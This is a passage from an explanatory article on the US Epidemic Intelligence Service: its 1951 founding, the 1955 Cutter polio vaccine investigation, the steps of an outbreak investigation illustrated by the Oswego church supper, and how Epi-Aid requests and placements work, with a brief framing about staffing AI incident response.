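# Standing field-epidemiology corps: how routine outbreak investigations prepare officers for emergencies, and whether AI incident response could be staffed the same way

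## What a field-epidemiology corps is and why the United States founded one in 1951

A field-epidemiology corps is a public body whose officers investigate ordinary disease outbreaks year-round and move to emergency work when a large epidemic strikes. The best known is the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), a two-year, on-the-job program in applied epidemiology that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since 1951. Many other countries now have similar programs. The model may also suit the investigation of serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), which in 2026 is mostly left to the companies that built the systems.

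Epidemiology is the study of disease in populations rather than in single patients. Alexander Langmuir, the physician who founded the EIS, taught recruits to "count cases and measure the population in which they arise" (quoted in *Bright, Aggressive, and Abrasive*, Kelsey's 2006 history of the service). The size of the population matters because twenty sick children could be most of a village school but only a tiny fraction of the children in a large city. The share of an exposed group that falls ill is called the attack rate, and a large difference in attack rate between two groups is often the first clue to a cause.

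An outbreak is an unusual cluster of illness, so recognizing one requires knowing the normal level. Surveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of health reports, supplies that knowledge. Kelsey writes that before 1950 the word referred to watching the contacts of people with a known infection. Langmuir applied it to diseases across whole populations, and malaria was an early demonstration. In 1950 his teams checked every reported case in six southern states. They confirmed only 55 in the laboratory, explained all but 19 of those as relapses, transfusions or imports, and found no clusters among the 19. Malaria had nearly disappeared, even though CDC was spending the largest part of its budget on it.

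Surveillance shows that something is wrong but seldom why. To learn why, officers carry out a field investigation, in which they go to the place, confirm and count the cases, compare the sick with the well, and try to stop the spread. Schultz and Schaffner recall in *Alexander Duncan Langmuir* (2015) that Langmuir called this "shoe leather epidemiology".

A government can also prepare for epidemics by stockpiling goods such as vaccines, which help only against the threat the buyers had in mind, or by keeping a reserve corps of vetted experts who hold other jobs and report for duty only in an emergency. A standing corps consists of full-time staff who do the same kind of work between emergencies as during them. It costs money every year, so its advocates have to explain why the yearly work is worth paying for even if a major epidemic never comes.

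### A shortage of epidemiologists and a war

CDC began in 1946 as the Communicable Disease Center, the successor to a wartime malaria program in the American South. The historical study *Giants on Clay Feet* describes it as an obscure office in Atlanta that still had to persuade Congress, the Public Health Service and the states to give it money and powers. Langmuir came from Johns Hopkins University in 1949 as chief epidemiologist. After a year of intensive recruiting, he had found only two young physicians to hire, both "genuinely interested but totally untrained", as he recalled in *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control* (1980).

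Langmuir also had a rival in the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, which had investigated epidemics with distinction for half a century and saw no reason to share the work. CDC officials asked whether NIH would answer every state's request for help. The reply was "Certainly not. Only the interesting ones." CDC promised to answer all of them, and Langmuir credited that promise with winning the job of investigating epidemics for his agency. The routine caseload later became the main argument for the corps's readiness, but CDC first committed to it to win a dispute over jurisdiction.

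The other half of Langmuir's case came from secret work on biological warfare. In *Early publications on BW theory*, a memorandum from around the time of the Gulf War, he recalled serving since 1947 on a top-secret committee whose expert panel judged biological attacks a distinct threat to the United States. In the summer of 1950, shortly after the Korean War began, the Surgeon General, who heads the Public Health Service, appointed him to the new civil defense administration's biological-warfare committee. There he wrote a public appraisal of the danger, using no classified data. CDC (1951) published an abstract of it in its May 1951 bulletin, two months before the first EIS class arrived. In a second paper, written in 1952 with his CDC colleague Justin Andrews, he argued for "a small measure of intelligent preparedness" to an audience of ordinary public health workers.

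The argument was that the country already had too few epidemiologists for its normal civilian needs, and that it needed still more if biological attack was even slightly probable. These epidemiologists would have to be on good terms with the state and local health departments that would see the first cases. Recruiting and training them was therefore prudent either way. People could support the program without agreeing on how likely an attack was, either as defense or for its work on polio and hepatitis. Joseph Mountin, the senior Public Health Service officer behind CDC's creation, supplied the name in a meeting when he "blurted out" that they needed an epidemic intelligence service.

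It is open to dispute how far the warfare argument was a sales pitch. Hamilton (2006), in *The Epidemic Intelligence Service*, written while he directed the program, reports that Langmuir first tried and failed to get money for training and only then "changed his tack" to the danger of a clandestine attack. The historians Fee and Brown (2001), in *Preemptive biopreparedness*, say he used the anxieties of the time to revitalize CDC. Langmuir's own account mentions no earlier failure. He does seem to have believed in the threat, since he reread both papers some forty years later and found nothing to retract.

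The sources also disagree about where the money came from. Hamilton writes that Congress funded the program in response to the defense argument, and Kelsey writes that CDC spent "germ warfare" money on ordinary outbreaks. Langmuir wrote that all the money came from programs against particular diseases and none ever came from a training budget. These accounts could both be true if the fear of attack got the program authorized while disease budgets paid for the posts. Langmuir's account is more specific, and he ran the program. If he is right, the officers had to justify their funding through their work from the start.

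The war also solved the recruiting problem, because physicians could satisfy a draft due to take effect in July 1951 by serving two years at CDC. After a year of almost no applications, Langmuir received a series of them in one week of September 1950. He wrote to medical schools and schools of public health for more, and the first class of 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer reported for duty in Atlanta early in July 1951.

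Their work was mostly unglamorous. Malcolm Denley, a member of that class, joined to meet his military obligation and spent his two years travelling around Texas investigating reports of smallpox, polio, measles, meningitis and ringworm (Global Health Chronicles interview, 2011). By Kelsey's count, the small corps answered more than two hundred calls for help in 1952.

### The Cutter vaccine, 1955

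The corps became well known through an investigation of polio, a viral disease that can cause permanent paralysis. The United States had counted nearly 58,000 cases in 1952. Jonas Salk's vaccine, which contained killed virus, went into use on 12 April 1955. CDC had planned to watch polio closely that season because its staff thought the vaccine might be too weak or similar diseases might confuse the count. Kelsey writes that they also considered whether the vaccine might be unsafe, but dismissed the possibility because they believed the field trials had settled the question.

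On 25 April CDC heard of a baby in Chicago who had polio and had received the vaccine nine days earlier. An EIS officer was there the next morning. A day later another officer telephoned from Napa, California, to report a second case. Hamilton writes that the count had reached six by the end of that day. All six children had received vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley.

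CDC's *Poliomyelitis Surveillance Report Number 1* (1955) records that Cutter's vaccine was withdrawn from use on 27 April and that the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, set up a Poliomyelitis Surveillance Unit under Langmuir the next day. This order of events differs a little from popular accounts, which tend to say that the EIS traced the cases to Cutter. According to Kelsey, Langmuir had left a meeting in Washington convinced that he had lost the argument for such a unit. A press officer then showed him the announcement, which she had drafted because Scheele "had to say something" to a roomful of waiting reporters.

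People already suspected Cutter's vaccine when the unit began work, but nobody knew whether it was to blame or whether the other manufacturers' vaccines were safe. A telegram to the Public Health Service's regional directors listed three explanations to test. The cases might be coincidence, since some vaccinated children would have caught polio anyway. The injection might have provoked paralysis, as doctors had seen with other vaccines. Or the vaccine might contain live virus.

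Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, published the following January, laid out the evidence:

- **Production lot.** Two lots that went to school clinics accounted for 67 cases among 44,000 injections, or about 152 per 100,000. Five other Cutter lots in the same clinics had rates between 12 and 15, and two had none.
- **Timing.** Most vaccinated patients fell ill 4 to 14 days after the injection. Cases in their families came mainly after 8 to 28 days, which fits a virus that passes from the child to a parent or sibling.
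- **Site of paralysis.** In 40 of the 61 paralyzed vaccinees, paralysis began in the injected limb. When the virologist David Bodian injected live virus into the calves of 32 monkeys, it began in the injected leg in 23, a similar proportion.

If the cases had been coincidental, they would not have been concentrated among recipients of two lots and their contacts. Provocation by the injection could explain paralysis in an injected arm, but not illness in relatives who had not been injected. Laboratories also recovered the same type of poliovirus in association with 100 of the cases. By late October the unit had accepted 204 cases: 79 in vaccinated people, 105 in their families and 20 in the wider community. Eleven of the 204 were fatal. The CDC later counted 260 cases in total.

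The original paper differs from the legend in two respects. One lot from another manufacturer, Wyeth, also came under strong suspicion after cases in Maryland, though repeated tests found no virus in it. And not all the forecasts were accurate, although William Foege, a later CDC director whom Schultz and Schaffner quote, praised Langmuir for predicting the size of the epidemic "with great accuracy". The prediction of 100 or more family cases was close. But the first forecasts for vaccinated children, which some epidemiologists made from only six cases, ranged from 100 to 500, and the true number was 79.

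The unit probably helped most by clearing the other manufacturers' vaccines. By 14 May Langmuir, Nathanson and Diamond (1955) had judged the cases that followed those vaccines to be coincidental. Scheele had recommended on 7 May that all polio vaccination stop, after more than four million injections, and releases resumed on 13 May under stricter safety standards. EIS officers then helped states measure how well the vaccine worked. In upstate New York the attack rate for paralytic polio was 4.0 per 100,000 among vaccinated children and 20.9 among the unvaccinated.

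### The claim that routine work keeps a corps ready

The founding argument and the Cutter success together support a claim that the program's leaders have made ever since, that people who investigate small outbreaks every month will be ready for a large one. The claim combines points about skills, working relationships and money, and any one of these could be true even if the others are false.

Routine investigations are meant to keep officers in practice, so that in an emergency they use skills they used the month before. In Kelsey's account, Langmuir reasoned that conventional outbreaks would teach officers what a deliberate one would demand, and he counted even false alarms as training. According to CDC's *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, Neal Nathanson, who ran the polio unit's daily work in 1955, had never taken the EIS course and learned on the job. His case favors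 practice over lectures, although Langmuir himself taught him. Fifty years later, Hamilton still presented the idea as a belief, writing that "we believe" these skills equip officers for bioterrorism. He had some grounds for it, since 113 officers had worked in the field on the anthrax letters of 2001. But he also reports that as that emergency went on, officers moved from tracing exposures to organizing antibiotics, managing logistics and explaining risk to the public. This gives a reason for doubt, because a small outbreak offers much less practice in those tasks.

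With a standing corps, officers, their former colleagues and the state health departments already know one another when an emergency comes. CDC paid for graduates to attend the EIS's annual conference partly for this reason. In 1980 Langmuir counted 267 graduates in federal, state and local posts and called them a "disciplined cadre of experts who know each other". Another 712 worked elsewhere, and he expected the vast majority to answer a call to duty, so the standing corps would also have produced a reserve corps. Langmuir cited no national disaster that had tested this forecast. The experience of 1955 supports it in part. Officers were already at work in the states and could report at once, but the regular reporting channels were too slow, so CDC had to ask every state to name a polio contact and build a national registry within days.

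One argument for a standing corps is that visibly useful work in quiet years protects its budget for bad ones. Before Langmuir arrived, Mountin had warned CDC's staff that the agency's funding would not survive budget cutters in Congress without a first-rate epidemiology program. The polio investigation brought CDC wide publicity when the *New York Times* ran the unit's daily reports on its front page for a month. Langmuir's memorandum compares the EIS with the civil defense program against biological attack, which grew out of the same fear in the same years. The civil defense program "atrophied to complete inanition", while the EIS, which had outbreaks to investigate every week, survived. One comparison cannot establish that visible work protects budgets, particularly as the Army's medical leadership and much of the medical profession were hostile to the whole subject of biological warfare.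 Visibility can also reduce support for an agency. In 1976 CDC led a national vaccination campaign against a feared swine influenza pandemic and had to stop it when some recipients developed a paralytic illness. The next administration dismissed CDC's director.

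## How an ordinary outbreak is investigated

Most outbreak investigations begin when a doctor, a laboratory or a member of the public reports unusual illness to a health department, which may then ask CDC for help. CDC's *Lesson 6*, a training text on outbreaks, divides the work that follows into thirteen steps, while *Conducting a Field Investigation* (King, Bensyl and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of CDC's field manual, divides it into ten. Officers often take several steps at once, or return to an earlier one when a later one fails.

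Before officers leave, they read about earlier outbreaks of the disease, ask the laboratory which samples it needs, and agree with local staff on who is in charge.

### From the first report to a hypothesis

Officers first confirm the diagnosis and check whether the number of cases is above normal. They use patients' records, laboratory results and surveillance figures from comparable weeks in earlier years, and they try to meet a few patients in person. Reported cases can rise without an outbreak because a new doctor reports cases that a predecessor ignored, a laboratory makes an error, or students return to a college town for the term. Four cancers in one neighborhood can alarm residents even when that is no more than the expected number.

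Next, investigators write a case definition, the rule for deciding who counts as a case. It combines symptoms or test results with limits of time, place and person. For example, a case might be anyone who attended a county fair and had diarrhea within a week of it. Many definitions distinguish confirmed cases, which usually have a positive laboratory test, from probable cases, which have the typical symptoms without one. *Multicounty Outbreak of Salmonella Agbeni Linked to Ice in a Cooler*, on a 2024 outbreak at an Illinois fair, reports seven confirmed cases and six probable ones.

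A common mistake is to build the suspected cause into the case definition. If officers suspect the west wing of a factory and count only sick people who worked there, every case will come from the west wing and they cannot compare it with the rest of the building. Officers usually start with a loose definition to avoid missing cases, then tighten it before the statistical comparison, because including people who never had the disease would make a real association harder to detect.

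The first known patients are often few and atypical, so officers look for more. They call hospitals, clinics and laboratories, sometimes appeal to the public, and ask each patient who else is ill. They can easily miss people with mild illness, who seldom see a doctor. Officers enter what they learn in a line list, a table with one row per person and one column per fact, such as age, time of onset, test result and foods eaten. CDC teaches them to "get it while you can", because if they leave a question out of the first interview, they have to find everyone again to ask it.

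They then describe the cases by time, place and person. For time, they draw an epidemic curve, a bar chart of how many people fell ill in each hour, day or week. Its shape depends on how the disease spread. If everyone was exposed to the same source at about the same time, the bars rise steeply and fall more slowly, and the cases all begin within the range of the disease's incubation period, the time from exposure to first symptoms. A source that stays contaminated for weeks tends to produce a plateau. Spread from person to person should in theory produce a series of increasingly tall peaks, but few real outbreaks show this pattern.

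Officers can also use the curve to estimate when people were exposed. In a 2001 outbreak of hepatitis A at a Massachusetts sandwich shop, the first case fell ill in the week of 28 October and the peak came a week later. Symptoms of hepatitis A appear about a month after exposure on average, and about two weeks after at the earliest. Counting back a month from the peak and two weeks from the first case gives early to mid-October. An employee diagnosed in mid-October had worked while infectious during that period.

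Officers describe the outbreak by place, mapping where the patients live, work or ate, and by person, tabulating traits such as age, sex and occupation. A common mistake is to map counts instead of rates. Between 1996 and 1998, Chippewa County in Wisconsin had 17 cases of a tick-borne infection and Rusk County had 9, but Rusk had the higher rate.

Officers use these descriptions, their knowledge of the disease and long, open-ended interviews to draw up a short list of explanations they can test. Sometimes the clue is a group with no cases. Jackson and Griffin's *Designing and Conducting Analytic Studies in the Field* describes an outbreak of bloodstream infections in 19 hospital patients who were receiving nutrition through a vein. None was a child, so the investigators looked at what the hospital gave only to adults and found a contaminated amino acid solution. Officers in a hurry may skip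 this stage and send out a questionnaire at once, but the study cannot identify a contaminated food that the questionnaire leaves out.

### Testing, acting and reporting

To test a hypothesis, officers compare people who got sick with people who didn't. The method they use depends on whether they can list everyone who was at risk.

If investigators can question everyone who might have been exposed, such as the guests at a wedding, they carry out a cohort study. They ask each person about the suspected exposures, then calculate separate attack rates for exposed and unexposed people. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the relative risk. A relative risk of 1 means that both groups fell ill equally often, and a relative risk of 6 means that exposed people fell ill six times as often as unexposed people.

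When illness is scattered through a town, officers cannot list everyone at risk, so they use a case-control study. They question the patients and a group of people from the same population who do not have the disease, called controls. Because the officers decide how many controls to recruit, the share of participants who are ill does not reflect how common the illness is in the town, and they cannot calculate attack rates. Instead they calculate the odds ratio, which is the patients' odds of exposure divided by the controls' odds. A group's odds of exposure are the number of people exposed divided by the number not exposed.

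CDC gives the example of an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, in a Louisiana town in 1990. Of 27 patients, 25 had shopped at one grocery store, compared with 28 of 54 controls, which gives an odds ratio of 11.6 (25/2 divided by 28/26). The investigators then asked where in the store people had gone. The answers led them to a machine that sprayed mist over the vegetables, and the laboratory found the outbreak strain in its water tank.

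If *a* and *b* are the numbers of exposed people who were ill and well, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for unexposed people, the relative risk is *a*/(*a*+*b*) divided by *c*/(*c*+*d*), and the odds ratio is *ad*/*bc*. When few people fall ill, *a*+*b* is almost the same as *b*, and *c*+*d* almost the same as *d*, so the two measures are nearly equal. When many do, the odds ratio is much larger. For either measure, officers usually also calculate a p-value, the probability of finding an association at least this strong if the exposure had no effect. They conventionally look for a p-value below 5 percent, but in a very small outbreak it may be higher even when the hypothesis is correct.

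Choosing controls is hard. Patients' friends are willing to help, but they tend to have similar habits, so comparing them with patients can hide the source. Strangers are less willing, and Jackson and Griffin write that investigators who dialed random telephone numbers often needed 50 or more calls to find one usable control. Sometimes CDC uses survey data instead. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2025) reports that in a *Salmonella* outbreak in December 2025, 20 of the 27 patients interviewed (74 percent) had eaten raw oysters, compared with 1.6 percent of people in a general survey of eating habits. People who answer surveys may differ from patients in other ways, but those differences are very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

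Some case-control studies do not identify a source. In an Ohio outbreak, also of *Salmonella*, the first study implicated no food. The investigators then noticed that every affected household included someone aged 15 to 35, compared with 41 percent of control households. They ran a second study, this time asking about drug use, and linked the illness to marijuana. The laboratory later grew the outbreak strain from marijuana samples that patients had provided.

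Once officers have evidence about the source or the route of spread, authorities can recall a food, close a kitchen, vaccinate people or isolate patients. CDC lists control measures as step eleven but tells officers to start them as early as possible. A single child with measles can justify a vaccination campaign before anyone knows where the child caught it. Surveillance has to continue afterwards, because the measures may have missed some places.

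Investigators finish by briefing the local authorities and writing a report, which recommends changes and may become evidence in a lawsuit. A report is less useful if it leaves out who was responsible. Beach (2026) writes in *FDA final report on Salmonella outbreak traced to japalenos* that in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its findings on contaminated jalapeño peppers without naming the grower or the exporter.

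### The Oswego church supper, 1940

Every EIS class since 1951 has practiced these steps on an outbreak in Lycoming, a village in Oswego County, New York. *Oswego* (Ames, Wheeler and colleagues, 2003) reproduces the full line list, so anyone can redo the calculations. Langmuir, a co-author, had used the exercise to train Navy staff during the Second World War.

On 19 April 1940 the village health officer reported an outbreak of acute stomach illness, and A. M. Rubin, an epidemiologist in training, went to investigate. Everyone known to be ill had attended a church supper the evening before, and family members who had stayed at home were well. Rubin could therefore study the guests as a cohort. He interviewed 75 of the 80 known attendees and found that 46 of them (61 percent) had been ill, mainly with nausea, vomiting, diarrhea and abdominal pain. None reported a fever, and all recovered within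 30 hours.

All but two of the 46 fell ill between 9 p.m. and 2:30 a.m., which fits a single shared source. For the 22 whose mealtime Rubin recorded, the incubation period ran from three to seven hours, with a median of four. This short delay suggests that bacteria had already made a toxin in the food, since most infections take longer to develop. The median is less exact than it looks because eight of the 22 gave the same times (supper at ten, illness at one) and may have answered as a group.

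Rubin had asked about fourteen foods and drinks. A recount of the line list for three of them gives these figures:

| Food | Ill among those who ate it | Ill among those who did not | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla ice cream | 43 of 54 (79.6%) | 3 of 21 (14.3%) | 5.6 |
| Baked ham | 29 of 46 (63.0%) | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 1.1 |
| Chocolate ice cream | 25 of 47 (53.2%) | 20 of 27 (74.1%) | 0.7 |

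The attack rate was 79.6 percent (43/54) among people who ate the vanilla ice cream and 14.3 percent (3/21) among those who did not. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a relative risk of 5.6. *Oswego*, as revised by Ames, Wheeler and colleagues (2012) for training in North Carolina, gives 5.7 because it divides rounded percentages. For the ham, the two rates are almost equal, and the relative risk is 1.1. Only the vanilla ice cream meets all three conditions investigators look for: a high attack rate among those who ate the food, a low one among those who did not, and enough eaters among the sick to account for most of the cases.

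Even if all five of the missing guests had fallen ill without eating any vanilla, the relative risk would still be about 2.6. The odds ratio in the observed data is 23.5. Reading it as a relative risk would exaggerate the danger fourfold, because this illness was common.

Chocolate ice cream appears protective, with a relative risk of 0.7, because most people who skipped it ate vanilla. In the line list, 25 of the 27 people who had no chocolate had vanilla, compared with 28 of the 47 who had chocolate. The comparison is cleanest among guests who ate only one thing. Three of the four who had only vanilla fell ill, and none of the five who had only chocolate did.

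One patient, an eight-year-old boy, fell ill at 3 p.m., before the supper began. Someone had given him a dish of vanilla at 11 a.m. while he watched the ice cream being frozen. According to the line list, he ate both ice creams and nothing else, so the other dishes could not have caused his illness.

The state laboratory found large numbers of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can produce such a toxin, in the vanilla ice cream, but only a few staphylococci in the chocolate. Rubin suggested that the servers may have contaminated the chocolate by using the same scoop for both, which would explain why three patients fell ill after eating chocolate but no vanilla. Officials condemned the leftover ice cream on a date Rubin's report gives as 19 May, probably a slip for 19 April.

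Rubin never found out how the bacteria got into the vanilla. The mix had stood overnight at room temperature, which let the bacteria multiply, but he reported that nobody who handled it had a visible infection. In 1972 Michael Gross, an EIS officer, visited Lycoming. He reports in *Oswego County Revisited* (Gross, 1976) that the village health officer was still in practice and remembered the outbreak vividly. The health officer said that one of the ice-cream makers had shown him a small, draining infection on her finger the morning after the supper. He had made no record of it, and neither of the two main makers remembered it, so the explanation remains unproven.

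The man who reported the outbreak had known the probable source from the first day, if his memory was right. According to the case study, Rubin got information from "the health officer" on arrival, but neither of the two trainees who worked on the case remembered meeting the village's officer. Gross wondered whether each had assumed the other had interviewed him.

### Adding genome sequences to the interviews

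In Oswego, the supper was an obvious link between the patients, and the laboratory confirmed what the interviews had already shown. But now, according to Food Safety Magazine, the first information about most foodborne outbreaks comes from a laboratory. Technicians read the whole genome of the bacteria from each patient and compare it with others in a shared database, which in the United States belongs to the PulseNet network. Patients whose bacteria are nearly identical may well have caught them from one source, even if they live far apart and have never met.

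*Nationwide outbreak of Salmonella Enteritidis linked to consumption of pumpkin seeds* describes how French investigators worked this way in a 2026 *Salmonella* outbreak. The national reference laboratory sequenced bacteria that hospitals and private laboratories had sent in, and compared them at 3,002 places in the genome. A confirmed case was a person whose bacteria belonged to one particular genetic cluster. The sequences could not show what these people had eaten, so public health staff telephoned them, or their guardians, with a 25-page questionnaire about foods and surroundings. Food inspectors used the answers, the names of the shops and supermarket loyalty card records to trace the suspect food back through its suppliers. Specialized laboratories then tested food samples.

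Without the sequences, investigators could not have distinguished these patients from other people with the same type of *Salmonella*. But a sequencing result came about four weeks after the first laboratory had isolated the bacteria, and few people can remember what they snacked on more than a month ago. Purchase records help because they do not depend on memory. *The role of contaminated eggshells used in poultry feed* reports that Dutch investigators used the codes on eggs in a similar way in an outbreak of 227 cases between 2023 and 2025. They traced the codes to particular farms, where they took swabs.

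A genetic match may not lead investigators to the source of an outbreak without a good patient interview. In January 2019 PulseNet detected a cluster of infections with *Listeria*, a foodborne bacterium that can be fatal. Investigators counted five patients in five states but could not identify a source, and they closed the case in April. CDC started again that December after four more matching patients were identified, according to *Two Concurrent Outbreaks of Listeria monocytogenes Infections Linked to Packaged Salads*. This time investigators had a lead from Canada, where a patient with closely related bacteria recalled eating packaged coleslaw from an American plant.

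Laboratory links can also prompt a second interview. *How public health laboratories and federal partners uncovered a multistate outbreak*, from the US Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), describes a patient who at first did not mention taking moringa powder, a plant supplement. After two states had connected the powder to their own cases, investigators called the patient back, and the patient confirmed taking it. A prompted answer like this is weaker evidence than a spontaneous one, because the question may suggest it. Even with these methods, many searches fail. Of the more than 30 outbreaks FDA investigated in 2025, thirteen remained unsolved (Beach, 2025, *FDA investigated more than 30 outbreaks in 2025*).

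### Judgments that a textbook cannot teach

Officers have to decide when their findings are good enough to act on, and there is no formula for this. Goodman, Buehler and Mott, in *Defining Field Epidemiology*, treat this as one of the main differences between field work and planned research. More people may fall ill if officers wait, but acting on a wrong guess may ruin a business and leave the real source in place. Usually some people argue for acting and others for waiting. At Crater Lake National Park in Oregon in 1975, investigators of a large outbreak of diarrhea put off control measures for one day to get firmer data. The delay led to a congressional hearing and accusations of a cover-up.

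Michigan officials faced a similar choice in 2026 during an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal illness caused by a parasite. Food Safety Magazine (2026) reports that 65.4 percent of patients with food histories had eaten iceberg lettuce and that nearly 70 percent of those interviewed had eaten at one restaurant chain. Iceberg lettuce is so common that the first figure is weak evidence without a comparison group. The officials still used these early interviews to guide public health measures and to help FDA direct its tracing, which eventually implicated one company's lettuce. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) shows that CDC also acted before all the results were in, naming a brand of prepared pasta meals as the source of *Listeria* infections while it waited to learn whether bacteria from the pasta matched those from the patients.

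Officers also need to recognize an important answer when they hear one. In late 2014, a standard questionnaire failed to identify the source of a *Listeria* outbreak of 35 cases, as did a second one that listed more than 500 foods. One investigator then held long, unstructured interviews. When he asked about holiday treats, a patient's wife mentioned prepackaged caramel apples, and he remembered another patient saying the same thing. Several colleagues listening to the call heard the same answer among hundreds of others but thought little of it. Caramel apples were the source. Jackson and Griffin conclude that one person should do at least five of the early interviews, because reading other people's notes is a poor substitute.

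Judging how long to continue is just as uncertain. In 1983 investigators put extraordinary effort into investigating a cluster of diarrhea, one of the most common complaints. They traced a drug-resistant *Salmonella* from the patients to hamburger, then to the meat supplier, and then to a single herd of cattle. Goodman and colleagues credit this work with a key role in showing that antibiotic use in cattle can lead to resistant infections in people. If the investigators hadn't found the source, the same effort might have looked like a waste of public money.

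An investigation also depends on whether people will talk. Health departments have legal powers to see records, but investigations go better when people cooperate willingly, and a restaurant owner whose livelihood is at stake may not. Publicity can help officers find patients, but it can also give them fixed ideas about the cause. Some people won't confide in a visiting official. The people Gross spoke to in Lycoming thought that the woman with the infected finger would never have told an outsider about it. The village health officer saw it only because he was visiting a patient in the house where she worked.

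## How requests, placements and supervision give officers regular practice

Officers can learn this kind of judgment only by working on real outbreaks, so the program needs a steady supply of them. Some come through Epi-Aids, short investigations that CDC carries out when a health authority asks for urgent help. Others arise during officers' two-year posts at CDC or in state and local health departments.

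### How an authority gets help

CDC's *Requesting an Epi-Aid* (2026) lists who may request one: state and territorial health authorities, elected leaders of federally recognized tribes, foreign health ministries, other federal agencies, the commanding generals of US military bases, and the CDC program that inspects cruise ships. A city or county may also ask, but CDC then makes sure the state knows and takes part.

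An official requesting help first talks to a CDC specialist on the problem or to the EIS staff, who watch a mailbox for requests from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. every day, according to CDC's *Requesting EIS Services*. The specialist and the EIS staff decide whether CDC can help. If it can, the official emails an invitation. CDC declined at least one request after the staff cuts of 2025.

An Epi-Aid team usually works on site for one to three weeks. It must include at least one EIS officer from outside the jurisdiction that requested help. A specialist from CDC headquarters supervises the team, while the authority that requested help leads the overall investigation.

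That authority also generally keeps custody and control of the data. The team's own record starts with the Epi-1 form, which sets out the problem, place, people involved and aims, and ends with a report of findings and recommendations. These reports go to CDC's director and the staff who need them, and CDC marks them as not for publication because the results are preliminary and may identify patients (Thacker, Stroup and Sencer, 2011, *Epidemic Assistance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*). Outsiders have to wait for an article, and many investigations don't lead to one. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Coronado, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that 394 of the 807 Epi-Aids of 2005–2014 (49 percent) had led to a publication by June 2015.

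CDC's instructions set no deadline for a team's departure, but in the known examples teams left quickly. On 4 October 2001 Florida's health department received a report of a possible case of inhalation anthrax. Hamilton writes that the EIS officer stationed in Florida began investigating immediately and that six EIS officers and other CDC staff flew in the same day. Four more officers went to North Carolina, which the patient had recently visited. The response to an ordinary request may well be slower, since this was a suspected anthrax case less than a month after the attacks of 11 September.

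CDC normally waits for an invitation because the states hold most of the legal power over public health in the United States, including the power to close a kitchen or isolate a patient. According to Sekar (2024), in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, CDC began as an agency to help states and localities control outbreaks, and on field investigations its staff still "act as consultants" to the state or the host country's health ministry. A team that arrived against the wishes of local staff would also get less done, because local staff know the hospitals and have to keep the control measures going after the team leaves.

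The drawback is that CDC may never see a problem that local officials would rather handle alone. In the first decade of Epi-Aids, from 1946 to 1955, the District of Columbia and six states requested none. One of those states was New York, then the most populous. Its health officer, Herman Hilleboe, reportedly said, "I don't want any of Langmuir's storm troopers in New York." Thacker and colleagues suggest that some states stayed away because of local politics, legal worries or personality clashes, or because visiting officers seemed not to respect local needs. Every state made at least one request in each later decade of the study.

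When an outbreak lasts much longer than three weeks, CDC sends one team after another. CDC's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*, its budget request for fiscal year 2027, reports that the agency sent three separate teams to Texas during a measles outbreak and made about 40 deployments to Kansas during a tuberculosis outbreak that ran from January 2024 to November 2025. It does not give the number of EIS officers among the people sent to Kansas.

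### The caseload since 1946

Thacker and colleagues counted 4,484 Epi-Aids in the bound reports from 1946 to 2005, or about 75 a year. The number rose from 136 in the first decade to 500 in the second and 1,077 in the third, then fell to 1,018, 907 and 846 in the next three. They attribute the decline to state and local health departments becoming better at investigating outbreaks themselves, and to the larger number of EIS officers already stationed in those departments.

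These counts leave out a lot of work. Kelsey's figure of more than two hundred calls for help in 1952 alone is larger than the Epi-Aid total for the first decade, so most of those calls cannot have become Epi-Aids. The Cutter investigation occupied almost every officer in the corps but was never labeled an Epi-Aid. An EIS officer stationed in the state health department led the investigation of a parasite in Milwaukee's water supply that made more than 400,000 residents ill, and that was not labeled an Epi-Aid either.

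All but three of the Epi-Aids in the first decade were about infections. Officers later investigated heat exhaustion in a garment factory in 1957, birth defects in 1964 and homicides in Atlanta in 1973. During the 1960s and 1970s they examined more than 100 cancer clusters in search of an infectious cause. They found none, but the work became the basis of CDC's chronic disease program. In 1983 they linked deaths in Alaska to three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles, and testimony to the federal product safety commission led to a national ban.

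Coronado and colleagues report that noninfectious problems accounted for 8 percent of Epi-Aids before 1960 and 22 percent in 2005–2014. International work also grew, from 11 percent of Epi-Aids in the first sixty years to 20 percent in 2005–2014. The shift away from infections has not been steady. *Examples of applied public health*, a review of work by officers at CDC's environmental health center, shows that environmental health staff led 126 Epi-Aids in 1976–1985 and 69 in 1996–2005.

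A varied caseload prepares officers well for an unfamiliar emergency because they get used to starting without a known cause. But some of these investigations have little in common with an epidemic. One team assessed sidewalks and ease of walking in West Virginia as part of CDC's work on obesity, and another surveyed shops to see whether they sold tobacco to minors. So a count of Epi-Aids somewhat overstates how often officers practice investigating outbreaks.

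Coronado and colleagues give yearly figures for 2005–2014. The lowest was 62, in both 2007 and 2014, and the highest was 104, in 2009, when an influenza pandemic accounted for 28. Without the pandemic, 2009 would have been an ordinary year with 76. Demand for routine help was fairly steady, which matters to a program that must commit to each class of officers for two years.

CDC's more recent publications use broader measures. The fact sheet *Epidemic Intelligence Service* (2025) gives "300+" public health investigations a year but does not separate Epi-Aids from the rest. *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) describes four Epi-Aids from fiscal year 2025: measles in Texas, severe reactions to an injected antibiotic in Alabama, drug overdoses in Maryland, and guests exposed to bats at a lodge in Grand Teton National Park. The highest serial number among them is 11, but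 the year's total may be higher because CDC presents the four as a sample.

### Selection, training and posts

Applicants are mostly doctors, veterinarians and scientists with doctorates. Almost everyone in the first class was a physician, but recent classes include more scientists. Of the 47 officers who started in July 2025, 23 were scientists with doctorates in fields including epidemiology, anthropology and zoology, 15 were physicians, five were veterinarians, three had doctorates in pharmacy and one was a nurse. In the class of 2026, scientists hold 26 of the 40 places.

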